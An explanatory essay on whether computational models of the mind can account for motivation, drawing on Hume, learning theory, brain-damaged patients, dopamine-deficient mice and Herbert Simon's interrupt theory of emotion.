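# Computer Models of the Mind and the Problem of Motivation

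## What do critics say computer models of the mind leave out?

A computational model of the mind is a theory that explains thinking as the processing of information by definite procedures, as in a computer program. Psychologists and philosophers took up such models in the 1950s and 1960s. Critics have complained ever since that the models explain how a person or machine reaches a goal, but explain very little about why it has the goal or cares about reaching it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser published an early version of this criticism in 1963, and the philosopher Margaret Boden was still making a version of it in 2018.

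Some critics mean only that the existing models are incomplete, while others mean that no model of this kind could ever have motives of its own. People often confuse the two claims, and distinguishing them takes some background.

### What the computational theory claims

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following a finite table of rules. He argued that such a machine, with the right rules, could carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person can perform on symbols with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested that a similar machine might be a good model of the mind.

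People often call the computational theory of mind "the computer metaphor". This is misleading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, because supporters hold that the mind literally is a computing system and that reasoning and decision-making are computations. On this view, the material makes no difference, since the same computation could run in silicon chips, neurons, or even pulleys and levers.

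The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the computational theory of mind into philosophy in 1967 and combined it with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, which is how it connects with sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. On this view, a silicon Martian could be in pain if it had a state that did the job pain does in people. Much of the debate about motivation depends on whether wanting is also a state of this kind.

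The computational theory of mind was the orthodox position in cognitive science for years. It now has rivals, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* still ranks it among the most influential and most contentious approaches to the mind.

### A problem-solving program and its goal

The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, is one such model. Its central method is means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon illustrated with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school.

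A program that works this way needs a description of the present state (child at home), a description of the goal state (child at school), and a table that pairs kinds of difference with actions that reduce them. It compares the two descriptions, finds a difference of distance, and looks up an action that reduces distance, which is driving. If the car won't start, the program sets up a smaller goal, a working car, and repeats the comparison: the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and so on until it reaches a step it can take at once. It stops when no difference remains between the present state and the goal state.

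The method explains quite well how people get things done, and it even covers one way in which they acquire new goals. Nobody gave the program the goal of getting a battery. But that goal is instrumental, meaning that the program pursues it only as a means to another, and at the top of the chain is a goal that somebody typed in. The table of differences has no entry that explains why the child should go to school at all, or why the parent deals with the battery instead of going back to bed. The method works the same way whether the goal is a child's schooling or a move in a logic puzzle.

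### Goal, motive, drive and desire

Four words need fixed meanings here, because everyday speech lets them slide into one another.

A goal is a state of affairs that organises a system's behaviour, so that the system changes its methods when circumstances change. By this definition, a chess program has a goal in some sense, because if its opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, it will search for another.

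A motive is whatever makes a system adopt a goal, start acting on it and keep at it. A chess program has a goal within the game, but nothing in it corresponds to wanting to play. It plays when someone starts it and doesn't look for an opponent. If the user closes the window in the middle of a game it is winning, nothing in the program registers that as a loss.

Drives are motives that grow with an internal need, as hunger grows with lack of food. The American psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of learning was prominent in the 1940s, treated the tendency to act as habit strength multiplied by drive, so when drive is zero, even the best-learned habit produces no behaviour. But many motives, such as wanting to keep a promise to visit an old friend, don't come from a bodily shortage and so are not drives.

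A desire is a mental state that represents an outcome and disposes its owner to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents a similar theory as the most widely held. The definition needs refining, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. The usual revision ties desire to belief, so that desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can then desire a mango but do nothing to get one because the shop is too far away.

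Philosophers have proposed other theories of desire, and whether a machine has desires depends on which theory is right. On the action theory, the chess program comes uncomfortably close to desiring checkmate, at least if its evaluations of positions count as beliefs. If desire is instead a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, the program has no desires unless it can feel something. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book on the explanation of action, Carruthers holds that a desire represents an outcome with some degree of pleasure built into it, and that many philosophers confuse such desires with mere goal states. If he is right, showing that a machine has a goal tells us little about what it wants.

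### Hume's passions and Guthrie's rat

The idea that thinking alone does not produce action is much older than computers. The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740). In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will".

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds and argued that neither could motivate anyone on its own. The first deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt. The second deals with causes and effects. Someone can use it to learn that one thing leads to another, but the knowledge changes nothing if they are indifferent to both. Hume argued that the impulse to act has to come from a passion, his term for ordinary desires as well as violent emotions.

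Philosophers usually put Hume's view as "belief alone moves no one", which is not quite his wording. He probably came closest in his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, where he wrote that reason, in the sense of "the judgment of truth and falsehood", can never by itself be a motive. Constantine Sandis, in his chapter *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’*, calls the view that belief cannot motivate by itself "the official Humean line" and concludes that Hume himself has no place in the modern debates that use his name. Some philosophers reject this view and think that judging an act to be good can move a person with no prior desire.

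A defender of computational models can accept all of Hume's psychology, because in means-ends analysis the table of differences and actions plays the role of belief and the goal state plays the role of desire. To challenge the models, a critic has to ask what goes into the goal state and why that should move anything to act.

Two centuries after Hume, psychologists had a similar argument about rats. The American psychologist Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze builds something like a map of it, along with expectations about what leads where. His colleague Edwin Guthrie, who wanted to explain learning through simple associations between stimuli and movements, attacked this view in *The Psychology of Learning*, first published in 1935. *Images and Plans* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) quotes his objection: "So far as the theory is concerned the rat is left buried in thought". Guthrie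 added that the theory leaves it up to the rat whether it ever reaches the food.

Guthrie objected that Tolman had described what the rat knows but had failed to predict what it does. Strictly, this is a complaint about action rather than motivation, but a 1937 exchange between them involved both. It concerned rats that had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. To get from the rat's expectation to its movements, Tolman had added the principle that an animal with the expectation tends to act on it, "given the proper conditions of motivation". Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning*, singled out this principle as an extra device that his own account did not need. But his account also included hunger. He wrote that the rat must be hungry, active and not busy fighting, and that "We usually take most of them for granted". Neither man explained the motive, which Tolman mentioned in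 a parenthesis and Guthrie listed among the background conditions.

Tolman conceded a surprising amount in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, but he also brought up latent learning, in which animals learn without making the correct response noticeably more often at the time. If those results hold (Tolman suspected that Guthrie didn't believe them), an animal can know something that its behaviour does not yet show. That counts against Guthrie's theory, but it also makes his question harder to avoid, because something must then turn the knowledge into behaviour.

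Miller, Galanter and Pribram sided with Tolman but thought that nobody had answered the criticism properly. Cognitive theorists assume that a hungry rat that knows where the food is will go and eat it, so there seems to them to be nothing left to explain. Miller, Galanter and Pribram replied that the gap from knowledge to action "is still there, still indefinitely large". They recalled that the psychologist Karl Lashley once told Wolfgang Köhler, who had studied insight in chimpanzees, that his position was somewhat like a magnificent steel bridge in Alaska. Lashley had gone to the bridge's dedication, walked across it, and found impenetrable forest on the other side.

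Anderson (1993), a psychologist who built on Newell and Simon's work, argued that their conception of problem solving solves the old puzzle about learning and performance and gives Tolman's insights a concrete form. This is a fair reply to Guthrie. In means-ends analysis, the program selects an action based on a known difference between the current state and the goal, then carries it out. A rat modeled this way gets to the food-box, but only because the food-box has already been set as its goal. The program explains how the rat acts on what it knows, but not why this rat is after food today.

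### Two objections

The modest objection is the claim that existing computational models leave motivation out. As an argument it runs:

1. A full explanation of what a system does must cover its motives, that is, what makes it adopt a goal, start acting on it and keep at it.
2. Existing computational models begin from a goal that somebody has supplied, and explain only the choice of means.
3. So existing computational models leave out part of the explanation.

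The second premise is a factual claim about the models researchers have built so far, and new models could make it false. The first premise is disputable because a theory of reasoning may not need to explain hunger, just as a theory of digestion does not need to explain arithmetic. If so, the objection applies only to models presented as accounts of the whole mind.

The strong objection is the claim that no computational model could have motives of its own:

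1. A system has motives of its own only if some outcomes matter to it.
2. Carrying out a computation, of whatever kind, is never enough to make an outcome matter to the system that carries it out.
3. A computational model has nothing to work with except computation.
4. So no computational model could have motives of its own.

Boden took this second line of argument in *Robot says*, her 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon. She argued that robots will not take over the world because they do not care about doing so; in the words of the subtitle, computers "can't have needs, cravings or desires". Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as saying that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling". Other critics base the second premise on the idea that a system must have something to lose before anything can matter to it.

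The objection depends almost entirely on the premise that computers can't have motivation, which is hard to establish. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), which discusses Boden's lecture, agrees with her that no current computer has anything really like human motivation, but finds no convincing account of why computers can't have it. A familiar argument is that a computer simulation of the weather does not produce real rain, so a simulated want is presumably not a real want either. A functionalist will answer that simulating some things amounts to doing them, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. The question is then whether wanting is more like rain or more like addition, and calling a computer's wants simulated does not settle it.

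Suppose someone tries to meet the modest objection by giving the problem-solving program a number that stands for fuel and falls over time, and a rule that replaces the current goal with "find fuel" whenever the number gets too low. The program now adopts a goal that nobody entered at the start of the run and acts on it until the number rises. This crude model has a part that functions as a drive, so the modest objection's second premise no longer holds for it without qualification. A defender of the strong objection can reply that the number's fall was no worse for the program than a rise would have been. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* includes a line in which Boden responds the same way to a computer's "anxiety", saying it wasn't real because "the computer couldn't care less".

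Even a sound argument that computation could in principle produce real wanting would not give psychologists a working model of hunger.

### Motives and consciousness

Boden's phrase "empty of feeling" can suggest that the problem of motivation is the same as the question of machine consciousness, and for some philosophers it nearly is. Galen Strawson holds that a desire for anything requires consciousness, so on his view a machine with no experience has no desires. One version of the strong objection therefore relies on a premise about consciousness, which needs its own defence.

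Many philosophers would reject the view that desires must be felt. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an approach that identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whether or not any particular feeling comes with it. Hume thought that some desires are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Carruthers argues that even pleasure can be unconscious, as with the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, which would allow a creature that can neither move nor feel to have them.

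The modest objection does not depend on consciousness, since a model could leave out motivation whether or not the system it describes is conscious. It is also not obvious that a conscious system would have motives, since we can at least describe a machine that experiences colours and sounds but is indifferent to them all.

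## What happens in people and animals when motivation fails but thought does not?

Patients with a rare kind of brain damage can reason about as well as before, but they do almost nothing unless someone prompts them. This suggests that motivation doesn't always come with thinking. If it did, the modest objection would hardly matter, because anyone who built a complete model of reasoning would get the motives with little extra work.

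### Patients who wait for a prompt

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first case in 1981. After a wasp sting led to brain damage, a 25-year-old businessman lay awake on his bed for hours, asked no questions and took no interest in anybody. When someone prompted him, he could still play high-level bridge. He was surprised by his condition but not bored.

*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes other patients with the same condition. One stayed in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth. When someone asked what he was doing, he said he was waiting for a light. Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. These patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

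The damage is usually to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help select and start actions. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported three patients with toxic brain damage. All three had normal intellectual capacities and at most mild trouble with movement, so neither low intelligence nor paralysis explains why they did so little.

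The failure can extend to basic bodily needs. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with two brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia, who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter coming. His wife said that he would have starved without her. An 18-year-old woman with the same syndrome sat in the sun for hours, felt the heat, and got second-degree burns. These are a magazine's retellings and are weaker evidence than the case reports. If they are accurate, a person can register a need, and even feel it, without acting on it.

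*Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) describes much the same thing in two people after strokes in the thalamus, a relay station that forms circuits with the basal ganglia. It compares the patients to robots because they needed "constant external programming" and lacked emotional reactions. A prompted patient is roughly like the General Problem Solver, in that someone else supplies the goal and the patient works out the means. But the likeness is imperfect, because a person who is completely indifferent to an instruction will not act on it. The man who started mowing when his son spoke must have kept some motive for complying, or at least a habit that had the same effect.

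We also need to rule out the possibility that starting things unprompted is simply harder than answering questions, so any sufficiently bad brain injury removes that ability first. If so, nobody should lose the ability to plan while keeping their initiative, or recover initiative while planning stays poor.

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a patient whose motivation recovered much more than his cognition. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, came out of a 15-day coma after a heroin overdose with no initiative and poor executive function, meaning the ability to plan, switch between tasks and hold back automatic responses. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he chose films to watch and went shopping regularly. His score for producing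 words by their first letter also rose, from 3 to 9, but remained below the norm of 16. In a card-sorting test he went only from two categories to three, where the norm is five, and his score on a general test of cognitive function fell from 22 to 20 out of 30.

Riveros and colleagues also cite two earlier patients. One, with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, a structure within the basal ganglia, had the behavioural disorder but no executive problems. The other, with damage to the upper part, had executive problems but no loss of initiative. The evidence comes from very few people, and LD's injury was diffuse, but together these cases count heavily against the duller explanation.

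### Squeezing on instruction and squeezing for money

Case reports can't show where the process breaks down between wanting and acting. To find out, Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues ran an experiment, published as *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), that compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated Parkinson's patients. Parkinson's disease depletes the brain's supply of the chemical messenger dopamine and often causes apathy too.

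Everyone squeezed a hand grip under two conditions. In one, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze. In the other, participants could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, as a sign of how strongly each sum affected them.

The patients with Parkinson's and those with auto-activation deficit did equally well when instructed, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients varied how hard they gripped with the sum on offer. People ordinarily vary their grip this way. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026), the peak force of 29 participants changed with the amount they stood to gain or lose.

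A toy equation captures the finding. Suppose that the force a person produces for money is

F = F₀ + kV

where F₀ is a baseline squeeze, V is how much the person values the sum, and k is how far that value passes into effort. In the patients, V seems to be normal and k is close to zero. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the evaluation of possible rewards.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that motivation can fail on its own, but it depends on inferring V from sweat. Skin conductance measures arousal, which can rise because the money attracts someone or because the test makes them nervous. With 13 people in each group, finding no difference is also weak evidence that there was none. And other patients report a loss of feeling. LD said he had no emotional reactions at all, and a retired teacher in the Scientific American article called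 her nephew's death tragic but "not such a big deal". So V could fall as well as k.

### Mice without dopamine

Animal experiments allow much finer control over what is missing. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, inactivated the gene for an enzyme that mice need to make dopamine, then restored it in the cells that make the related messenger noradrenaline, so the mice lacked only dopamine. The mice were born in the expected numbers, but within a few weeks they became sluggish and stopped feeding.

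The researchers then injected the mice with L-DOPA, a substance that the body turns into dopamine. Within minutes the mice were more active than normal mice and ate more. Since most features of the relevant brain circuits also looked normal, the mice evidently had the circuits they needed for eating but were not using them. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that these mice starve by four weeks of age without treatment, but that a daily dose restores activity and feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can study them with and without dopamine. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that just 10% of the normal dopamine level in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, is enough. That might help explain why Schmidt's Parkinson's patients,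 who were short of dopamine but not without it, still squeezed harder for more money.

A later experiment, reported in *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), came closer to the idea of a drive. Researchers gave the mice insulin or a compound that stops cells using sugar. Normal mice respond by eating. The dopamine-deficient mice's bodies detected the shortage and adjusted their blood sugar in much the usual way, but the mice did not eat.

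But dopamine is also essential for movement, and a mouse that can barely move will not eat even if it wants to. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers watched the mice for the first six hours of the night, up to 72 hours after their last dose of L-DOPA. The mice started about as many feeding bouts as normal mice and spent about as long on them, but ate less. They also had trouble with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them gel. The researchers conclude that the mice were still motivated to eat. If so, the original result comes partly from mice that tried to eat but did it badly, and the patients, who can move when asked, are better evidence for a loss of motivation.

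The condition in the mice differs from the human syndrome. LD's doctors gave him up to 750 mg a day of levodopa, the substance given to the mice, and saw no change. Restoring dopamine helps little if the damage is in the cells that should respond to it.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

The psychologist Kent Berridge believed that wanting a reward and liking it were two aspects of the same thing until his own experiments on rats changed his mind. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he recalls that most researchers in the 1980s would have said a dopamine-deficient mouse doesn't eat because food no longer gives it pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had proposed that the brain turns dopamine signals into pleasure.

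Researchers measure liking by watching a rat's face, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. They measure wanting by how hard the rat works for a reward. As *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* summarises, raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, and blocking dopamine makes them less willing to work, but neither reliably changes the signs of liking. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* notes that dopamine-deficient mice also still prefer sugar to plain water. Researchers usually take this as evidence that the mice like sugar, but the mice show their preference by drinking, so they must still have some wanting too.

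Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he uses it to mean a sometimes unconscious pull towards rewards and their cues. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* stresses that this pull need not involve a goal. A desire, in the sense defined earlier, represents an outcome, so "wanting" can occur without desire. The results are hard to reconcile with Carruthers's view that pleasure is part of desire, unless he treats this pull as something other than desire.

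Edmund Rolls rejects the sharp division. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that this specification both makes an animal work for a reward and produces the emotion when the reward arrives, so evolution would need only one set of instructions. He calls the dissociation "apparent" and links the "wanting" results to learned approach towards rewards. The dispute matters a good deal for theories of pleasure but less for the modest objection, because both sides think that something besides reasoning has to make the animal seek food.

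### Is motivation a separate part of the mind?

In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004), the neurologist Michel Habib describes motivation as a distinct function between emotion and action, based mainly in the basal ganglia and their connections. He argues that neurologists had neglected it, partly because they treated the control of action either as general arousal or as purely cognitive.

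A patient who needs prompting may still be motivated. *Role for Left Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Generated, but not Externally Cued, Language Production* (2025) describes people who had trouble speaking spontaneously after brain surgery but could still respond to cues. They were clearly motivated, since they engaged with the tests and tried to communicate with the examiners. Most recovered within a month. In a conference abstract, Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare auto-activation patients' difficulty starting thoughts to the way people with Parkinson's disease can freeze while walking.

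The man with the lawn mower fits this reading quite well. He had gone to the mower and put his hands on it, so he had presumably adopted the goal of mowing but could not start. The grip experiment fits less well. Patients who could not get started should have failed to squeeze or squeezed late, but these patients reportedly did not squeeze harder for more money. Both problems may be present, since brain damage may be able to separately impair adopting a goal and acting on it.

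Apathy can also result from a failure of thinking. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) treat auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy, but they also include a "cognitive" form, in which people do less because they have difficulty working out a plan of action.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has long argued that the brain does not divide neatly into cognitive regions and emotional or motivational ones. *Relationships among cognition, emotion, and motivation* cites his work among research that treats these processes as closely interacting, and *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* finds too little reason to assume that motivation and cognition are separable. Part of the overlap comes from how psychologists define the terms. If motivation includes choosing goals by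 their predicted value, it includes prediction, which requires knowledge.

The anatomy is also unsettled. Riveros and colleagues assign motivation to the lower part of the striatum and cognition to the upper part, but Palmiter, in the title of a review, calls the upper part essential for motivated behaviour. Still, parts can interact closely and be distinct. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but doctors can tell which has failed. *Anything You Can Do, You Can Do Better* proposes such an arrangement, in which the lower striatum passes on the effect of incentives to different cortical networks for mental and physical tasks. The patients' cases make it hard to believe that motivation and cognition are one thing, but they don't show that either has clear boundaries.

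### What follows for the two objections

This strengthens the modest objection. A person can have the knowledge, intelligence and muscles for an action and still not act, much like the rat buried in thought in Guthrie's complaint. A theory that covers only those three things will therefore predict behaviour that doesn't happen.

The same evidence does not support the strong objection, because a brain lesion does not test whether computation can make an outcome matter to a system. Damage to the visual cortex can leave people blind while they reason normally, and nobody concludes from this that vision is beyond computation. If anything, the grip experiment suggests that a model could include motivation, because the link it describes takes the value of a reward as input and produces effort as output. Theorists already build such models. *Hierarchical Active Inference* sets out a computational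 theory with a "cold" side for plans and probabilities and a "hot" side for bodily drives and the value of rewards.

A defender of the strong objection can say that a program with k still wouldn't care, just as they said of the program with the falling fuel number. The evidence from patients and mice doesn't settle this. It also doesn't show that the missing part is a computation, since that part could depend on the chemistry of dopamine or on having a living body to keep alive.

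If Pessoa is right, the modest objection becomes harder to meet. Engineers could not model reasoning first and add a motivation module later, because value would affect what the system attends to, remembers and thinks about. A model that left value out would therefore be wrong about reasoning too.

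## Can a program be given many motives?

A program like the General Problem Solver has no goal until somebody types one in. The obvious remedy is to build motives into it. Herbert Simon, who helped design the General Problem Solver, explained how to do this in 1967, in reply to a criticism that Ulric Neisser had published in *Science* in 1963.

Neisser named three characteristics of human thinking that no existing or planned program had. Human thinking draws on a lifelong process of growth and adds to it. It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that connection. It also nearly always serves many motives at once. A student working on a geometry proof may be curious about the answer, keen to impress her teacher and afraid of failing, and the work will make her slightly better at geometry. A 1963 program that proved the same theorem did so for only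 one purpose, which somebody else had chosen.

Neisser's claim falls between the modest objection and the strong one. It covered only the programs people had written or had in mind, but he also thought that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought.

### Simon's reply

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) accepted most of the description. He agreed that emotions played almost no part in existing programs and that most of these programs seemed to pursue a single top-level goal. He promised to deal with emotion and multiple motives, and left growth to another paper. He also wrote that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers can do, so his reply does not directly address the strong objection.

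Like most theories of this kind, Simon's kept the assumptions that the mind does roughly one thing at a time and that a hierarchy of goals directs it. For example, a routine for walking to the 1400 block calls smaller routines for walking the length of one block and crossing an intersection, and these call routines for moving the left foot and then the right. Everything the system does serves the routine at the top. People giving a talk, by contrast, can have several goals at once. They watch their listeners' faces and adjust, because they want to inform the audience but may also want to please it, impress it or earn its love.

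A system that does one thing at a time can serve several goals only if it sometimes stops pursuing one of them, so Simon listed four ways a subgoal can end. For someone looking for a flat, the search ends in achievement if she finds the flat she wanted. It ends in satisficing, Simon's word for settling for what is good enough, if she takes the first one below a certain rent. It ends in impatience if the month runs out and she takes the best she has seen, and in discouragement if she has tried every agency and found nothing. Chess programs already used rules of this kind.

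Once goals can end, a program can pursue several in turn. In Simon's scheme, a drive such as thirst evokes a goal, and if the organism is busy, the goal joins a queue until the current program finishes. A fixed timetable would work as well for needs that return regularly, such as sleep. A queue works only if satisfying all the needs takes a small fraction of the available time, and if each drive evokes its goal well before the need becomes critical. For example, an animal that takes a day to find food must get hungry at least a day before it would starve.

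Simon also pointed out that one goal can contain many criteria. A hungry gentleman, for example, puts on a dinner jacket and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal", since we could equally say that the man's goal is to dine in his dinner jacket. Chess programs likewise assessed the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. Simon thought existing programs looked single-minded largely because programmers had made the criteria too simple, not because the programs lacked the mechanisms to handle more complex ones.

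In the chess case, though, the many criteria are all means to one end. The program protects its pieces because that helps it win. Neisser was writing about motives, and the gentleman's wish to eat does not serve his wish to look respectable, or vice versa. Simon partly admits the difference in a footnote, where he allows that satisfying hunger may in some sense be a more fundamental goal than dining in a dinner jacket.

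### Thirst, hunger and interruption

Queues fail when a need can't wait, so Simon added an interrupt system. While the main program runs, a second process checks more or less continuously for conditions that call for a change of plan. When it detects an urgent need, it sets the main program aside, and the system may later resume or abandon it. The trigger can be a loud noise or other outside event, a bodily need, or a memory that brings on anxiety.

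Simon proposed that each bodily drive grows with the hours of deprivation, and faster if the body stores less of what it needs. When a drive reaches its threshold, its goal becomes urgent and interrupts whatever is going on.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that thirst rises by 5 units an hour and hunger by 2, that both start at zero, and that each interrupts when it reaches 20. Satisfying a drive takes almost no time and resets it to zero. A drive that rises by r units an hour then interrupts every 20/r hours, which is every 4 hours for thirst and every 10 for hunger. Someone with a 12-hour task would have this day:

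| Hour | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8 | Stops to drink |
| 8 | 20 | 16 | Stops to drink |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Stops to eat |
| 12 | 20 | 4 | Stops to drink |

If the same person had only a queue, thirst would have reached 60 by the end of the task. With interrupts, neither drive goes above 20.

This is an advance on means-ends analysis, in which every new goal is a step towards the one somebody entered. The goal of drinking at hour 4 is not a step towards finishing the 12-hour task, and nobody entered it that morning.

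The example also shows a limit of the scheme. If the task lasts 20 hours, thirst and hunger reach their thresholds at the same moment, and the thresholds alone don't determine which one the person should satisfy first.

Simon then identified the interrupt system with much of what people call emotion. A sudden, intense stimulus disrupts the brain's electrical activity, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating) and usually produces feelings. Simon thought the interruption in the brain came first and caused the arousal, because animals still behave emotionally after substantial damage to the connections between the two systems.

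The proposal explains some familiar facts rather well. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. With practice, talking and balancing become a single program that needs fewer interruptions, and the rider gets less flustered. The proposal also explains how an emotion can become useless, because an intense and persistent stimulus keeps interrupting the response that would have dealt with it.

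### Did Simon change the subject?

Simon wrote that we can use the word motivation "simply to designate that which controls attention at any given time". This definition seems both too broad and too narrow. A flashing advertisement can control a reader's attention without making her want anything. A mother may go a whole afternoon at work without thinking about her son and still want him to be safe. Simon could answer that she is ready to be interrupted, since a call from the school would make her stop working at once. That is a good answer, but it places the motive in her readiness to be interrupted, not in whatever controls her attention at the time.

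The definition does have some explanatory use. In the 1930s and 1940s, Tolman's side and Hull's argued over latent learning, because Hull's theory made learning depend on reward. If motivation affects learning only by directing attention, animals should be able to learn about things that bring them no reward, mostly when no other strong need is pressing. Simon found this reasonably consistent with a published review of the experiments. The match is weak support because he already knew those results, but he also made a riskier prediction. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get an electric shock, but a hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt and so learn less about the shock.

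Simon's reply is thin on feelings. He promised that his expanded system would meet Neisser's demand for an intimate association between thinking and "emotions and feelings", but then said he would deal with the interruption of goals and largely ignore bodily arousal and the feelings that go with it. He assumed that arousal produces the feelings and didn't argue that a program with interrupts would have any. In another footnote, he conceded that the theory probably doesn't cover intense aesthetic emotion, such as people may feel when listening to music, because nothing has interrupted them.

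He did much better on multiple motives. His system adopts and drops goals according to its own internal state, and these goals do not all descend from one top goal. It therefore does much of what a motive does and, like the program with the falling fuel number, at least partly escapes the modest objection. But the system does not explain why it has these drives and thresholds. Animals have theirs because of natural selection, whereas a program has them because a programmer wrote them in, and critics deny that such a drive is the machine's own.

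The charge that Simon redefined motivation also assumes that the word names one thing. Murayama and Jach (2025) reject that assumption in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. They complain that psychologists treat motivation as a black box that causes behaviour, without explaining what is inside. In their view, people see motivation in the regularities of behaviour and experience, but it is not a single cause. They argue that researchers should look for the mental computations that produce those regularities.

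If they are right, Simon had no reason to add motivation as a separate ingredient once he had described how a system starts, stops and switches goals. The patients with auto-activation deficit don't refute this, since damage to one mechanism could remove most of what we call motivation even if the word names no single part of the brain. But the argument supports Simon only on what his mechanisms do, and they don't keep a person at a new goal once the interruption is over or explain how anyone comes to have a new kind of goal.

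### Emotions that do more than interrupt

The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird took up the problem of persisting with a goal in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987). They built on Simon's theory but objected that emotions do not occur only with interruptions. A mood can last long after the event that set it off. Happiness is an even clearer case, because in their theory it occurs when a plan is going well and makes the person carry on.

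They proposed that an emotion is a crude signal that spreads through the whole mind, more like a hormone than a message, and puts it into a particular mode. If you are watching television alone in an empty house and hear a door open, fright interrupts you, as Simon would expect. But the vigilance that follows matters just as much, because it keeps your attention from returning to the television before you have found out who is there. The mode lasts until you satisfy the new priority or give it up.

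Oatley and Johnson-Laird link each of their five basic emotions to a typical turning point in a plan. For example, people who lose a major plan feel sad, and either do nothing or look for another plan. A threat to self-preservation makes them anxious, and frustration of an active plan makes them angry, so they try harder or attack. Disgust makes them reject a substance that tastes wrong. The theory was not yet a program, but Oatley and Johnson-Laird hoped others would explore it in computer programs.

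A program at Stanford had already used emotion in every decision. *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (Faught, 1977) describes PARRY3, which simulated a paranoid patient. A psychiatrist interviewed it by teletype. The program had six "affects", numbers that represented emotions. Fear, for example, rose when the program anticipated pain and then faded. At each step, the program found all the rules whose conditions were met and acted on the one with the highest affect.

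According to the theory of paranoia behind the program, a paranoid person searches what others say for hints that he is inadequate. When he finds one, he imagines accepting it, anticipates humiliation, and blames somebody else instead. Faught wanted ordinary motivational processes, skewed to an extreme, to produce this behavior without special machinery for paranoia. Such a motive affects both how the system interprets a sentence and what it does next, as Pessoa's view of the brain would lead us to expect.

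Fourteen years after Neisser's article, a program did link its thinking closely to something that played the role of emotion. But Neisser had asked for feelings, and calling a number "fear" does not show that the program felt fear.

### Choosing between motives

Simon's thresholds did not determine what to do when two needs become urgent at once. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleagues made that kind of choice central to their work. Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why robots will have emotions* that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, and that understanding emotions therefore requires studying how a whole mind is put together.

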